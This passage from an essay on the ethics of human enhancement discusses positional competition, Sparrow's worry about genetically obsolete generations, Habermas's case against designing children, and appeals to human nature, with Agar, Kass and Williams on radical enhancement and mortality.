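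Enhanced workers might also benefit other people. Douglas reports that Buchanan expects enhancement to make people more productive, which would lower prices, speed up science and help with problems such as pandemics. A cancer researcher with a better memory might beat a rival to a job and then find a cure that saves the rival's life. Height is closer to the lawyers' case. A taller man may do better at job interviews, but it is hard to see who would gain if every candidate were taller.

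The lawyers started out equal, but real competitors often don't. Douglas imagines Jane, a student who can't afford the latest textbook but can get a cognitive enhancer that her classmates aren't using. Taking it makes her classmates less competitive and in that sense harms them. But they already had an unfair advantage, so she may have no reason not to take it. A ban on the enhancer would keep the richer students ahead unless someone also bought Jane the textbook.

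A tax might do better than a ban. Savulescu mentions that two of Sparrow's other critics have proposed one. A tax of 4 on the lawyers' drug would make it pointless for both of them, because each would gain only 3 by taking it. Clara would still buy the memory treatment, since it improves her position by 9. A tax can discourage purely positional enhancement while letting people buy what they value for its own sake, though a high tax would make it harder for the poor to buy any enhancement.

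A treaty binds only the countries that join it. Annas and colleagues cite the enhancement enthusiast Gregory Stock, who argues that their treaty would be unenforceable because each country could profit by breaking it and capturing the market. If countries were competing only for relative position, they would be like the two lawyers, and all of them would gain from a treaty that inspectors could enforce. If enhancement made a country's people healthier and more productive, many countries would have good reason not to join.

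### Yesterday's children

The lawyers could take their drug at any age, but some enhancements might be available only before birth. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, argues that large genetic improvements will probably require editing an embryo, so a person could receive them only once. If the technology improves quickly, each year's children will be born with better enhancements than the previous year's, and everyone will eventually be out of date.

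Suppose each year's enhancements add one more IQ point than the previous year's. At 40, a woman whose parents had her edited in 2040 will be competing with 25-year-olds edited in 2055, who are 15 points ahead of her. She can retrain if her skills go out of date, but she can't have her genes edited again as an embryo. Sparrow predicts that employers would want young people for a few years and then lose interest in them. Her parents would know that, by their own standards, they had given her less than younger children have. People would begin to rank each other by the year of their enhancement, and might come to think of themselves as manufactured things that the next model will improve on. Unenhanced people would become outdated too, even if only a few others used the technology.

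Sparrow admits that much of this is speculation, and he doubts that progress will be so fast. But he thinks enthusiasts have to assume rapid progress, since otherwise the debate isn't urgent. Schaefer (2019), in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, replies that we can take enhancement seriously and still expect it to be slow. Thousands of genetic interactions affect traits such as intelligence, so a big improvement would mean editing a great many genes at once. Scientists would then have to wait until the children grew up to learn whether it had worked. Edits would also involve trade-offs. For example, the gene that He Jiankui edited to protect babies against HIV may also affect their resistance to West Nile virus. With enough of these, it becomes hard to say which year's children are better.

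The speed at which edits improve matters a great deal. During the 20th century, IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade, probably because of changes in people's surroundings rather than their genes. If edits improved at that rate, the woman edited in 2040 would be only 4.5 points behind the 25-year-olds. Societies have lived through a change of that size without producing a class of obsolete people. But a firm that believed in the newest edits might turn down applicants with older ones without good evidence that the difference matters. Companies already sell predictions about embryos long before anyone can check them against the adults they become.

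Sparrow doesn't say whether enhancement should be banned. Savulescu grants that there may be a problem but argues that a ban would be the wrong response. In his example, editing could let a child live to 160 instead of 80, and in ten years it will let children live to 320. He says he would be furious if his parents had not been allowed to give him the extra 80 years because later children would get more. He also blames much of the predicted misery on envy, which he thinks we should try to reduce through education or perhaps moral enhancement.

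This is convincing about length of life, because living to 160 is no worse for someone when others live to 320. It doesn't apply to the woman looking for a job in 2080, who may envy nobody and will still be out of work if employers prefer the 25-year-olds. Her problem is like the lawyers' race, except that she can't join in. Whether she is worse off overall depends on what else her enhancement does for her and how much she gains from what the cleverer people make. A state could also help her with ordinary measures, such as unemployment pay and laws against age discrimination.

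Savulescu has a more specific answer to the fear that children will resent their parents for not waiting. A child can't complain that her parents should have waited ten years before conceiving, because they would then have had a different child (the non-identity problem). She could complain only if they could have frozen her embryo and edited it later. Savulescu suggests a law against freezing embryos for long periods, which would remove most of this complaint while leaving parents free to enhance.

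Sparrow exempts therapy from his argument because it has an end point. Once a treatment has made a child healthy, no later treatment can make her health out of date. Enhancement could have an end point too. Savulescu considers a maximum lifespan of 160 years. Once parents could reliably give their children that lifespan, no later child could be given a longer one. Savulescu dislikes such a limit because it would deny people further good years, but Sparrow's argument gives no reason to forbid the first 80 extra years if the improvement will stop there.

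## Being the author of one's own life

Someone who believes her genetic edits are out of date may start to think of herself as a manufactured thing. Jürgen Habermas thinks seeing herself that way would harm her even if no better edits ever came along. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argues that people can see their lives as fully their own only because nobody designed them.

The book grew out of lectures Habermas gave in 2000 and 2001. It argues against "liberal eugenics", the view that parents should be free to choose their children's genes according to their own values, much as they choose schools. He wants an argument that believers and atheists could both accept, so he asks what the parents' choice would do to the person the embryo becomes. He doesn't claim that nature is sacred or that an embryo already has human rights.

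### The grown and the made

Habermas thinks we distinguish the made from the grown without reflection, and that we count ourselves among the grown. A carpenter makes a table by imposing a plan on wood, while a farmer or a doctor has to respect the way a living thing grows and heals by itself. Genetic design would blur the distinction. If Lena's parents had edited her genes when she was an embryo to give her an ear for music, she would still have grown in the womb, but her parents would have treated part of her as material for their plan.

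Habermas explains why this might matter to Lena by borrowing the philosopher Helmuth Plessner's distinction between being a body and having one. When Lena runs for a bus, she is her body, but when she looks at an X-ray of her knee, she sees a thing she has. Habermas thinks she must feel at home in her body in the first way to regard her actions as her own. If she learned that her parents had designed part of her, she might look at herself more often as she looks at the X-ray.

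Habermas also thinks that freedom needs a starting point that other people did not set. Lena's upbringing has shaped her, and to judge it and take a stand on it, she has to distinguish herself from what others have made of her. He suggests that her body helps her do this if no other person controlled how it began. He cites Hannah Arendt, who thought that we can start new things because each of us came into the world as a new beginning.

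This is the least secure part of the argument, as Habermas acknowledges. He asks whether an uncontrolled beginning is essential and admits that people might find out about the design and say "so what?" Lena doesn't seem to need such a beginning to be the author of her life. She can distinguish her own decision to give up the violin from her parents' decision to edit her, even if her parents have influenced everything about her.

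### Two harms

Habermas predicts that design could harm Lena in two ways. She might stop seeing herself as the sole author of her life, and she might stop seeing herself as the equal of the people who designed her. The argument about authorship has four steps:

1. To take full responsibility for her life, a person has to see herself as its sole author.
2. Parents who choose a child's traits to suit their own preferences fix an intention for her life in her body.
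3. If she rejects the intention, she can neither remove it nor argue with it.
4. So she may come to see her parents as co-authors of her life.

The conclusion includes the word "may" because a lot depends on Lena. If she loves music and makes her parents' hopes her own, Habermas expects no alienation. He compares such a child to one who happily enters the family trade. But Lena might want to be a carpenter, and her parents can't know that beforehand. Habermas thinks this risk is enough to condemn the choice.

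Habermas's argument about equality starts from the fact that children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents. One dependence remains, because they can never beget their parents in return, but he says it concerns only their existence, not what they are like. A designer decides some of what the child is like, and the two can never change places: "The product cannot, to put it bluntly, draw up a design for its designer." He thinks people can treat each other as free and equal only if no one's dependence on another is irreversible.

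Habermas thinks a democratic law couldn't repair the inequality, even though Lena would grow up to be one of the citizens who make the law. Requiring certain enhancements for everyone would impose one view of the good life on people who reject it, and merely permitting them would leave each decision with the parents.

But the act Lena can't reverse is in the past, and it gives her parents no lasting power. When she is thirty, they have no more control over her than other parents have over their grown children. A woman whose heart a surgeon repaired when she was a baby can never do the same for him, and nobody thinks this stops them being equals. The inequality would have to lie in how Lena sees herself. Habermas says as much in reply to his critics. He doesn't expect others to discriminate against people whose parents designed them, but he fears that those people would devalue themselves.

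### Genes and upbringing

Sandel sees little difference in spirit between choosing a child's genes and pushing her through coaching and tennis camps. Habermas thinks upbringing is different because it takes place between people who can talk to each other. A child whose parents nag her to practise can argue or refuse, and later she can work out why they pushed her so hard, but she can't respond in these ways to a gene they chose for her.

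Arne Johan Vetlesen (2005), reviewing *The Future of Human Nature*, defends the contrast on the grounds that upbringing allows a child to resist her parents and influence the outcome. Joel Anderson (2005), also reviewing the book, illustrates it with a heated session of family therapy, in which a son can challenge what his parents did to him. But if they had programmed his height, it would be the result of natural causes, which argument can't influence.

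Some training, however, starts before a child can object and affects her for life. Parents may drill a four-year-old in tennis because a champion has to start early. Habermas replies that if the effects are irreversible, the drilling is open to the same criticism, so it can't excuse genetic design. This is a good answer to anyone who defends editing by pointing to pushy parents, but it works less well for irreversible choices that nobody minds. If a couple could raise their daughter in either Finnish or French and they choose Finnish, they decide her mother tongue. She is no less the author of her life for that, even though she may never speak French quite like a native.

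The contrast also compares the wrong things. Lena can't argue with her genes or her accent, but she can argue with her parents about their hopes for her, whether they acted on them with an edit or with violin lessons. The DNA contains no intention, and another girl might have inherited the same sequence by luck. Lena can't give the trait back, but whether this is a burden depends on the trait.

### Presumed consent

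Habermas accepts some genetic interventions. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient presumes that she would agree if she could, and Habermas would allow changes to an embryo on the same basis. The doctor has to treat the embryo as the person who will one day be able to say yes or no, and he may presume a yes only when he is preventing evils that are "unquestionably extreme and likely to be rejected by all". He could therefore correct a mutation that would give a child a short and painful life, but he couldn't give Lena an ear for music, because she might not have wanted one.

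In one passage, though, Habermas says that strengthening the immune system and prolonging life are consistent with clinical goals, even though they are "positive" changes. This permits more than his official test does, since a weaker immune system than one might have had is hardly an extreme evil, and neither, for most people, is failing to reach 120. Perhaps he really cares about whether we can safely presume consent, and extreme evils are the clearest case. But he also writes that even health is not equally valuable in every life, and that a mild physical handicap might prove an advantage.

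The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, one of the critics Habermas answers, doubts that anyone would later object to having been given a better memory or more intelligence. These capacities help with almost any plan. A good memory is as useful to a carpenter as to a violinist, so it widens Lena's choices instead of steering her towards one. Habermas accepts that more general traits are less likely to confine a child. But he says parents can't be sure these traits will do her good, since being unable to forget can be a curse and a very clever child may suffer from envy or restless ambition.

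The science writer Jon Turney, in *Will we be the authors of our lives?* (Times Higher Education, 2003), calls this reply particularly weak because the benefits might well be worth the risk. He seems right about modest gains. Doctors presume consent when they give blood to an unconscious stranger, even though a few people refuse transfusions on religious grounds. If nearly everyone would be glad of a slightly better memory, parents have similar grounds for presuming that their daughter would be.

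The consent test works badly for temperament. Habermas lists docility among the traits that could confine a child more than a general capacity would. If parents made their daughter docile, she might grow up to approve of the edit. Her approval would be good evidence only if she were still able to refuse it, and the edit might have made her a person who approves of what her parents do.

Anderson's more basic objection is that a child whose doctors cured her as an embryo can't change places with them any more than Lena can with her parents. If presumed consent makes the cure acceptable, then what matters seems to be consent alone, not whether the relationship is one-sided. Anderson adds that most parents who enhance would mean well, so requiring a doctor's caring attitude would exclude very few enhancements. Habermas can answer that he requires a good reason to expect consent as well as good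 intentions. But then whether an enhancement is acceptable depends on what people would agree to. Wienmeister (2022) argues in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* that if a community came to see some enhancement as part of a good life, and could expect future people to agree, Habermas would have no compelling argument against it.

### Being free and feeling free

Several critics accuse Habermas of believing that genes program a life. Wienmeister describes their objections, which rest on the unpredictable way genes and surroundings interact, a point Kahane also stressed. But Habermas can accept this unpredictability, because he says the harmful change "would take place in the mind", however much or little effect the genes had. Even if the edit gave Lena no musical talent, she would still know what her parents had wanted her to be.

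Anderson makes the worry easier to share with the example of a friend who is 7 feet 3 inches tall. Strangers kept asking whether he played basketball, so he had a T-shirt made saying he doesn't. He got his height by chance. If his parents had chosen it in the hope of raising a basketball player, every stranger who asked would remind him of their plan. He could still refuse to play, but he couldn't avoid having to refuse. That burden would be real even if his genes determined nothing except his height. The point applies much less to memory, because strangers can't see how good someone's memory is.

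The American philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked Habermas why it should matter to Lena whether her genes came from chance or from a designer. She wouldn't have chosen them in either case, as Sandel also pointed out. Habermas answers that somebody is responsible for genes that were designed. Lena can demand to know why her parents gave her a musical ear when athletic ability would have been more useful to her.

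This is true, but it applies to unedited children too. Habermas and Sandel both acknowledge that a child could blame her parents for leaving her genes alone. As Wienmeister points out, unedited children might therefore also see themselves differently. Parents could not protect their child from this by declining to edit her. But having someone to blame isn't the same as losing authorship of one's life. A woman whose parents kept her out of school can blame them all her life and still be the author of what she did next.

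Anderson also asks what kind of harm Habermas has in mind. If the harm lies in how designed people would feel, the claim is speculative. Anderson expects their reactions to vary as much as people's reactions to learning that they were conceived by artificial insemination. If designed people would lose some moral standing regardless of how they felt, it is hard to see why the loss should trouble them.

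The same problem arises in a case Ronald Dworkin put to Habermas, in which the child never learns of the edit. Habermas replies, plausibly, that hiding it from her would be a further wrong. But a lie can be wrong even if what it hides was harmless. If Lena never found out, she would have no conflict with her parents' intentions, and the deception would be the only injury left to explain.

A feeling of being unfree can still do damage. A man who wrongly believes his door is locked will stay in the room, and Lena might never try carpentry if she believed her genes had destined her for music. But she would be mistaken about genes, and someone could correct her. Her parents could help by telling her truthfully that they would be just as pleased if she became a carpenter. If they would be disappointed, she has a problem that many unedited children also have.

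### Species ethics

Habermas thinks more is at stake than the feelings of individual children. He uses "moral" for questions about what is just for everyone and "ethical" for questions about who we are and how we want to live. Modern societies mostly let people answer ethical questions for themselves. A Catholic and an atheist can disagree about the purpose of life and still agree that stealing is wrong.

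He makes an exception for what he calls "species ethics", meaning our shared understanding of what it is to be human. He argues that morality depends on people seeing themselves as the authors of their own lives and as one another's equals by birth. If genetic design became routine, people might gradually stop seeing themselves this way. This could happen without anyone arguing against equality, as people got used to practices that made it harder to believe in.

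Moral rules can't settle whether to prevent this, because the question is whether we want to go on living by moral rules at all. Habermas appeals instead to what we value about being human. He thinks life without mutual respect, guilt, forgiveness and solidarity would be unbearable. He admits that this isn't a conclusive moral argument, but says it gives us a reason "to proceed with caution and moderation". Anderson finds it unclear how humanity as a whole could reflect on such a question, or how the answer would create duties for a particular couple at a clinic.

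The link between design and the loss of morality is also uncertain. For centuries most Europeans believed that God had made them for a purpose, and they still held each other responsible for what they did. Habermas replies that in the religious picture the creator isn't one of our equals and makes human beings free, whereas a human designer puts his own preferences into an equal. That explains why Lena might resent her parents' choice more than a believer resents God's, but it doesn't show that she would stop holding people responsible. Resentment suggests the opposite, since she would be holding her parents responsible for their choice.

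Mary Rorty (2004), in *Habermas on the Human Future*, asks whether morality could extend beyond our species. A society could give genetically altered people the same rights as anyone else, and in science fiction such as *Star Trek*, creatures quite unlike us live as moral equals. She notes that people have often described moral progress as extending rights to those once excluded, such as slaves and women. Rorty thinks Habermas might accept such a morality, provided that it still protected embryos from other people's purposes. Her examples show that equality doesn't depend on having similar bodies, but people whose parents had designed them might still not feel like anyone's equal, as Habermas worries.

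Recent defenders of Habermas have moved his argument away from the individual child. Wienmeister reads it as an invitation to decide what kind of people we want to be, and in particular whether we want parents to have this power over their children's genes. On this reading, the argument doesn't depend on exactly how much an edit would change a child's character. Wienmeister thinks this answers the charge that Habermas relies on bad biology, though it turns the argument into a question that people could reasonably answer either way.

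In *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?*, Edward Hockings (2024) re-evaluates the book after twenty years of criticism. He thinks the argument from autonomy is promising, but only if it focuses on how societies turn children into individuals, a process that could change radically. Suppose most parents chose their children's talents. Schools might sort pupils by those talents, and teachers might stop asking a girl what she wanted to be. Lena could be untroubled by her own edit and still have fewer chances to find out what she liked.

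This is a better argument than the one about Lena's private feelings, because a society can narrow people's lives without their noticing. But it is a prediction about schools and parents, and schools could ignore their pupils' genetic records, or a law could forbid schools to see them. Hockings recommends a precautionary approach and thinks objections based on autonomy alone are too narrow to show everything Habermas's social theory could contribute.

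### Adults who alter themselves

None of this gives Lena a reason to leave her own genes alone as an adult. If she has gene therapy at forty to improve her memory, she is the author of that change. Habermas says his argument against determination by others doesn't apply when a person chooses the change herself, and he compares such a case to cosmetic surgery. Turney makes the same point in Times Higher Education. In an earlier lecture, Habermas suggested that adults who correct their own genomes would also raise questions about how humanity understands itself, but he doesn't explain whose authorship they would damage.

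Habermas says the argument would also no longer apply if Lena could painlessly undo what her parents had done. The objection therefore depends partly on the present limits of medicine. If doctors could one day reverse an edit in an adult, Lena could give up her musical ear, and keeping it would be her own decision.

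## A shared human nature

When Lena alters her own genes at forty, nobody else is deciding any part of her life for her. Many bioconservatives would still object, because they think she is tampering with human nature, which she shares with everyone else.

Writers on enhancement use "human nature" for at least three things: the traits typical of our species, a standard for judging whether a human life is going well, and the common ground that lets people understand one another. A change to one need not affect the others. If every baby were born with perfect pitch, a typical human trait would have changed, but nobody would live a worse life or find their neighbours harder to understand. So each idea needs its own argument against enhancement.

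### The traits typical of our species

In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of our species and come from our genes rather than our surroundings. He means "typical" statistically, so human nature includes both our average height, for example, and the spread around it. Apart from Factor X, his more practical reason for leaving these traits alone is that rights and institutions have to suit the needs and feelings people typically have. We treat the right to life as basic because almost everyone fears a violent death, and he thinks communism failed because it ignored people's natural preference for their own families and property. If enhancement changed such feelings, our institutions might no longer suit us, and we would have lost our guide to building better ones.

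Laws have to suit the people who live under them. Inheritance law would make little sense in a species whose members didn't care about their own children. But a better memory wouldn't change such feelings, and when people do change, they can change their institutions too. Germany's first state pensions, in 1889, started at 70, an age most Germans never reached. Longer lives have since put pension systems under great strain, and governments have redesigned them.

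In *Human nature and enhancement* (2008), Buchanan makes two objections to appeals to human nature. First, human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, so altering it is not wrong in itself. Second, altering it need not leave us unable to tell good from bad, because we already judge human nature by a conception of the good. In *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, Daniel Groll and Micah Lott quote an example from Buchanan's later book, *Beyond Humanity?* Evolution may have given people a bias against anyone they see as an outsider. The bias would then be natural, but there might be fewer wars if it were weaker. Buchanan compares our nature to a painter's canvas. The painter has to consider the canvas's size when she decides what to paint, but its size doesn't determine whether she should get a different one.

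He is right that a trait isn't valuable just because it is natural. Someone might value human nature simply because it is ours, but that is a separate argument. He is less convincing when he says there is no reason to believe that removing some of the bad traits would do unacceptable damage to the good ones. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a child against malaria, but two copies give her a painful disease. Love and jealousy may be linked in a similar way, as Fukuyama suspects. Such links are a reason for caution about particular traits, whether or not those traits are typical of humans.

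### What would count as changing it

The philosopher Norman Daniels asks what it would take to change human nature. As Bostrom and Savulescu summarise his view, human nature is a set of dispositions, so the same nature can produce very different traits in different surroundings. Well-fed children, for example, grow taller than hungry ones without having a different nature. The concept is also selective, since it includes rationality but not nasal hair, and it describes the whole population rather than any one member.

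If Lena doubles her memory, then, she changes herself but not human nature. Changing human nature would require altering a central disposition in a large part of humanity. More than 100 million babies are born each year, so even a million edited babies a year would be less than 1% of births. Daniels concludes that few proposed enhancements, if any, would have such far-reaching effects, according to Robert Streiffer's 2010 review of *Human Enhancement*, the collection that includes Daniels's chapter. Daniels suspects that changes to our surroundings are the greater threat.

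Eric Juengst, another contributor, raises a related problem for the treaty that Annas and colleagues proposed to preserve the human species. The species changes slightly with every birth and death. If the treaty forbade every change, people would have to stop reproducing sexually and clone themselves instead. If it forbade only changes to the traits that define us, it would permit most of the genetic modifications it was meant to stop. Annas and colleagues could avoid this problem by dropping references to the species and listing the techniques they want to ban, as much of their draft already does. They would then need some other reason for banning those techniques.

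Daniels's argument works well against the claim that a single edited child threatens human nature. It is less reassuring over several centuries, since an edit that became as common as vaccination would eventually reach nearly everyone. *The ethics of impossible and possible changes to human nature* (2012) accepts that edits made one person at a time are unlikely to change the species, but points out that we can imagine altering humanity as a whole, for instance to protect people if their environment changed. We could weigh that proposal like any other decision with large effects, and it might be the right thing to do even though it would change human nature.

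### A standard for human lives

Groll and Lott accept Buchanan's objection to treating typical traits as valuable, but they think it doesn't apply to another idea of human nature. Thousands of mayflies hatch for every few that reach adulthood. A statistical description of mayflies would mostly describe ones that died young, yet we know what a mature mayfly is and that the others failed to become one. So we must have some idea, not derived from counting mayflies, of how a mayfly's life is supposed to go. Groll and Lott call the human version of this "human form" and, as Aristotelians do, take it to be a standard of what is good for us. A cactus benefits from sunshine and a salmon from a cold stream because these help each to live well as the kind of thing it is.

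Groll and Lott think there is some reason against an enhancement that would destroy part of human form, but they deny that their view is conservative. If 90 per cent of adults had a heart defect, the defect would be typical of us without being part of human form, and they say the same of bias against outsiders. They also see no objection to removing a vulnerability that is only a side effect of something useful. A deer's skin tears easily because it has to be flexible, but a deer with skin both flexible and tough would be better off. Our vulnerability to heartbreak may be different, because we couldn't lose it without losing the openness that love requires.

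This explains why health matters better than any appeal to averages, but it runs into trouble when people disagree about what belongs to human form. For example, we call bias against outsiders a defect because we already think it is bad, as Buchanan says we do. Groll and Lott reply that the idea of well-being doesn't settle anything either until someone says what it consists of. That is fair, but it means that a bioconservative can't show that an enhancement is bad just by saying it departs from human form, and has to explain what good we would lose.

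Groll and Lott reach one conclusion that bioconservatives might welcome, which is that it makes no sense to recommend a radical enhancement on the grounds that it would be good for us. They argue that a tiger that could do philosophy would need such different capacities that it would no longer be a tiger, so we can't say that philosophy would be good for tigers. But a woman whose intelligence grew a little every year for a century, and who still remembered her childhood and loved her brother, could sensibly say that the change had been good for her. Groll and Lott can answer that her form must have stayed stable enough for her to survive the change, and they allow that small improvements might transform human form over time. Their conclusion then applies only to changes so great that nobody survives them, which may leave out much of what other writers call radical enhancement.

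### Judging enhancements by basic goods

Natural-law writers, who base morality on what fulfils human beings, are more willing to say what the goods are. In *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law* (The New Atlantis, 2008), Ryan Anderson and Christopher Tollefsen list the "basic goods", which people can reasonably pursue for their own sake. These include life and health, knowledge, the enjoyment of art, skilled work and play, friendship, marriage, a just society, harmony within oneself, and harmony with God or whatever else gives the universe meaning. Money isn't on the list because people have reason to want it only for what it buys.

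Anderson and Tollefsen don't mind if our bodies change, as long as we remain free, rational animals who flourish through these goods. They apply two tests to the aim of an enhancement. The enhancement must aim to let people share more fully in a basic good, without deliberately damaging another good or giving them only an illusion of the first. It must also aim to help people act, rather than act for them. Larger lungs pass, because a singer could hold longer phrases and a swimmer could stay underwater longer. Perfect pitch also passes, because a musician with it must still learn to make beautiful music. An implant that replaced soldiers' senses with a navigation system would fail if it left them unable to enjoy painting or music.

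The second test gives different results for different goods. If someone downloaded a knowledge of chemistry into your brain, you really would know chemistry, though you would have missed the chance to make yourself a chemist. But nobody could download a friendship, because it involves commitments that only the two friends can make. Anderson and Tollefsen say the same about virtue, and conclude that research into downloading character or genetically eliminating hostility is misguided.

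Bioconservatives are right about downloaded friends, but they go too far with hostility. A man with a violent temper might take a drug that gave him two more seconds to think before he hit someone. He would still have to decide not to, so by their own reasoning the drug would improve a capacity and leave the choice to him.

They also object to many of the methods. They reject research that destroys embryos because they think an embryo is already a person, and they reject IVF because they think it treats a child as a product. These objections would rule out most germline enhancement today, even for an excellent purpose. But the objections apply equally to curing disease by the same methods, and they don't apply to an adult who has gene therapy on her lungs.

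### Common ground

People understand strangers partly by imagining being in their place. This works because strangers also get hungry, grow old and fear for their children. A jury can judge whether a frightened man acted reasonably because its members have been frightened themselves, and readers can still understand Achilles' grief for his friend about 2,700 years later. If some people never felt fear or never lost anyone, others would find them harder to understand, and perhaps harder to live with under the same laws.

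The argument has some force, but people can understand an experience reasonably well without having had it, often by listening to those who have. Midwives who have never given birth help women in labour, and blind people talk with sighted people about what sighted people see. A woman whose memory was twice as good as her husband's would have no trouble understanding why he forgot things. Mutual understanding is at risk only if some people change greatly and others don't. If everyone changed together, they would still understand each other, though they might no longer understand older works such as Homer's.

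In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Nicholas Agar develops a version of this worry about the enhanced person herself. He supports moderate enhancement and thinks many objections to enhancement are really objections to too much of it. His examples of too much, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, include running a marathon in fifteen minutes and living for a thousand years. It doesn't matter to him whether these powers come from genes or implants.

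Under what Agar calls the objective ideal, an enhancement is worth more the more it improves a capacity. Agar prefers an anthropocentric ideal. He judges enhancements by human standards, so a smaller improvement can be worth more than a larger one. He borrows a distinction between external and internal goods from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A chess player's prize money is an external good because she could have got it in some other way, while the pleasure of finding a clever endgame is internal to chess.

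In *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher discusses Agar's objection to radical enhancement. Agar argues that we can't accurately imagine what the activities of radically enhanced people would be like from the inside, an ability he calls "veridical engagement". An amateur runner can imagine, more or less, what a champion feels in the last mile of a marathon, but not what someone would feel running at nearly 170 kilometres an hour, the speed needed to finish in fifteen minutes. Agar therefore thinks we are right to take little interest in such feats, and that radical enhancement would have us exchange internal goods we now enjoy for ones we have no reason to want.

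Danaher (2014) notes in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?* that Agar recognises this argument covers only internal goods. If a radically enhanced scientist cured cancer, her patients wouldn't care whether they could imagine her train of thought.

### An effortless marathon

Suppose Nadia has a treatment that lets her run for hours without tiring. She finishes a marathon in three hours without any training, chatting to other runners the whole way. She gets the external goods, including the medal and the money she raised for charity. But she loses the internal good of having to pace herself and keep going when she badly wants to stop, which for many runners is the point of a marathon.

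But three hours isn't superhuman, since thousands of people run that fast every year. Omar, by contrast, can run a marathon in fifteen minutes, but only after years of training and only if he judges his pace exactly. He sometimes fails, and he is exhausted when he succeeds. His speed is far outside the human range, yet his race has kept much of what Nadia's has lost. The marathon is spoiled for Nadia because it takes no effort, not because she has gone too far beyond human limits.

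Nadia could also look for something harder, such as running across a continent. Agar might reply that she would then lose her connection to her earlier achievements. She might come to think of a five-hour finish she was once proud of as we think of a toddler's first steps. That is a real loss, though most parents are delighted by those steps, and adults don't usually regret learning to walk properly.

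Growing up poses a wider problem for Agar. A boy of six can't accurately imagine falling in love or being absorbed in a difficult novel, and by the time he can, he will have lost most of his interest in toy trains. Nobody thinks he would be wise to stay six. Agar does have an answer to the objection that people would be glad of radical enhancement afterwards. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace people with copies that have their memories but little of their emotional depth. The copies are content, but we have good reason not to want to become one. So we can't always trust approval that comes after the change, as with the child whose parents made her docile. This is a good reason to refuse treatments that would make us care less about what we now value. It may not apply to Omar, whose treatment made him faster, because he may love his wife and his running as much as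 ever.

People could also reach radical enhancement through a series of moderate steps, each small enough to imagine from the one before. Someone at the start might not understand someone at the end, but nobody would have to choose a life they couldn't imagine.

Sports organisers can protect the goods of their sport through its rules. Streiffer describes the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö's view that elite sport explores the limits of human achievement, but objects that an athlete with three-metre legs would still be human, so anything he achieved would be within those limits. Still, organisers can decide which limits their sport explores. Cyclists cover the marathon distance much faster than any runner, and nobody thinks they have ruined running, because they don't enter the same races. López Frías, in *The use of performance-enhancing technologies in sports*, uses Agar's ideas of intrinsic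 goods and veridical engagement to decide which technologies sport should allow. Race organisers could exclude Nadia and Omar on such grounds without a ban on their treatments.

### Kass on mortality

Death is the hardest limit to assess. Everyone dies, and almost everyone wishes that they and the people they love could live longer. But some philosophers think that much of what is good in human life depends on the fact that life ends. If they are right, mortality is more like our vulnerability to heartbreak than like the deer's thin skin, because removing it would also remove much of what is good.

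Kass makes this case in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001). He thinks people engage more deeply with their work and their families because they know their time is short. Someone who could always do a thing later might never do it. He also thinks mortality makes life serious. Homer's gods are beautiful and ageless, but they are frivolous beside the human heroes, who can show a courage the gods can't because they can die for something. Finally, he argues that people who hoped to live indefinitely would have less reason to make way for the next generation, and the world would lose the freshness of people seeing it for the first time.

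Deadlines concentrate the mind, but death needn't come at 80 to do so. In 1850, a twenty-year-old Englishwoman could expect to live to about 60. A twenty-year-old Englishwoman today can expect to live past 80, and there is no sign that she loves or works less seriously as a result. Peter Lawler, another conservative, fears that victories over nature will come partly at the expense of love, family, art and virtue. Ronald Bailey quotes him in The New Atlantis (2011) and replies that enhancement will tend to support virtue. That remains to be seen, but the fall in child mortality is encouraging. Parents in rich countries now rarely lose a child, and they seem to love their children no less than parents did when they had to expect such a loss.

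The comparison with Homer's gods also requires people who can't die, and no medical treatment could produce them. Suppose people stopped ageing and kept the yearly risk of death of a young adult in a rich country, about 1 in 2,000. The number of years *t* after which half of them would have died is given by

(1 − 1/2,000)^*t* = 1/2,

which makes *t* about 1,400. They would live for a very long time, but a firefighter could still die in a burning house. She would be risking more years than a firefighter does now, so she would need at least as much courage.

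Kass's argument about the generations is much harder to answer. In a stable population of *N* people who each live exactly *L* years, there are *N*/*L* births a year, and people under 20 make up 20/*L* of the population. With 8 billion people and lives of 80 years, there would be 100 million births a year and a quarter of the population would be under 20. If people lived to 160, there would be 50 million births a year and an eighth would be under 20. If they lived to 1,000, there would be 8 million births a year and one person in fifty would be under 20. Births could stay higher if the population grew, but it could not grow forever on one planet.

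Some evidence suggests that established figures can hold newcomers back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found that after eminent life scientists died early, researchers who hadn't worked with them published more in the dead scientists' fields, often with new ideas. A world run by people who had held their posts for 400 years might be short of fresh thinking.

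However, the scientists could have made room by retiring. Fixed terms in office and limits on how long anyone may run a laboratory would give younger people many of the same openings, though powerful old people might resist such rules. These rules wouldn't bring back the missing children. Their absence is a real loss to the world, but it doesn't make death good for the woman who dies. The loss also grows with the length of life, so it counts far more heavily against living to 1,000 than to 100.

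### The tedium of immortality

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would be bad for the person living it. The essay is named after a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, who took an elixir of life in the sixteenth century and has remained 42 for 300 years. Everything bores her and she feels nothing for anyone. She refuses to take the elixir again, and she dies.

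Williams thought death could harm the person who dies. We want some things, such as a comfortable bed, only on the assumption that we will be alive. Other desires, which he called categorical desires, give us a reason to stay alive. A woman who wants to finish her novel or see her daughter grow up wants to live so that she can, and death is bad for her because it prevents this. Living on is worthwhile for her only if the person who lives on is still her and that person's life is connected enough with what she wants now.

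He then posed a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, eventually everything that could happen to someone of that character will have happened to her, and she will run out of categorical desires. If her character keeps changing enough for new things to interest her, the woman alive in a thousand years will have aims that mean nothing to Elina now, and Elina would have no more reason to look forward to that woman's life than to a stranger's.

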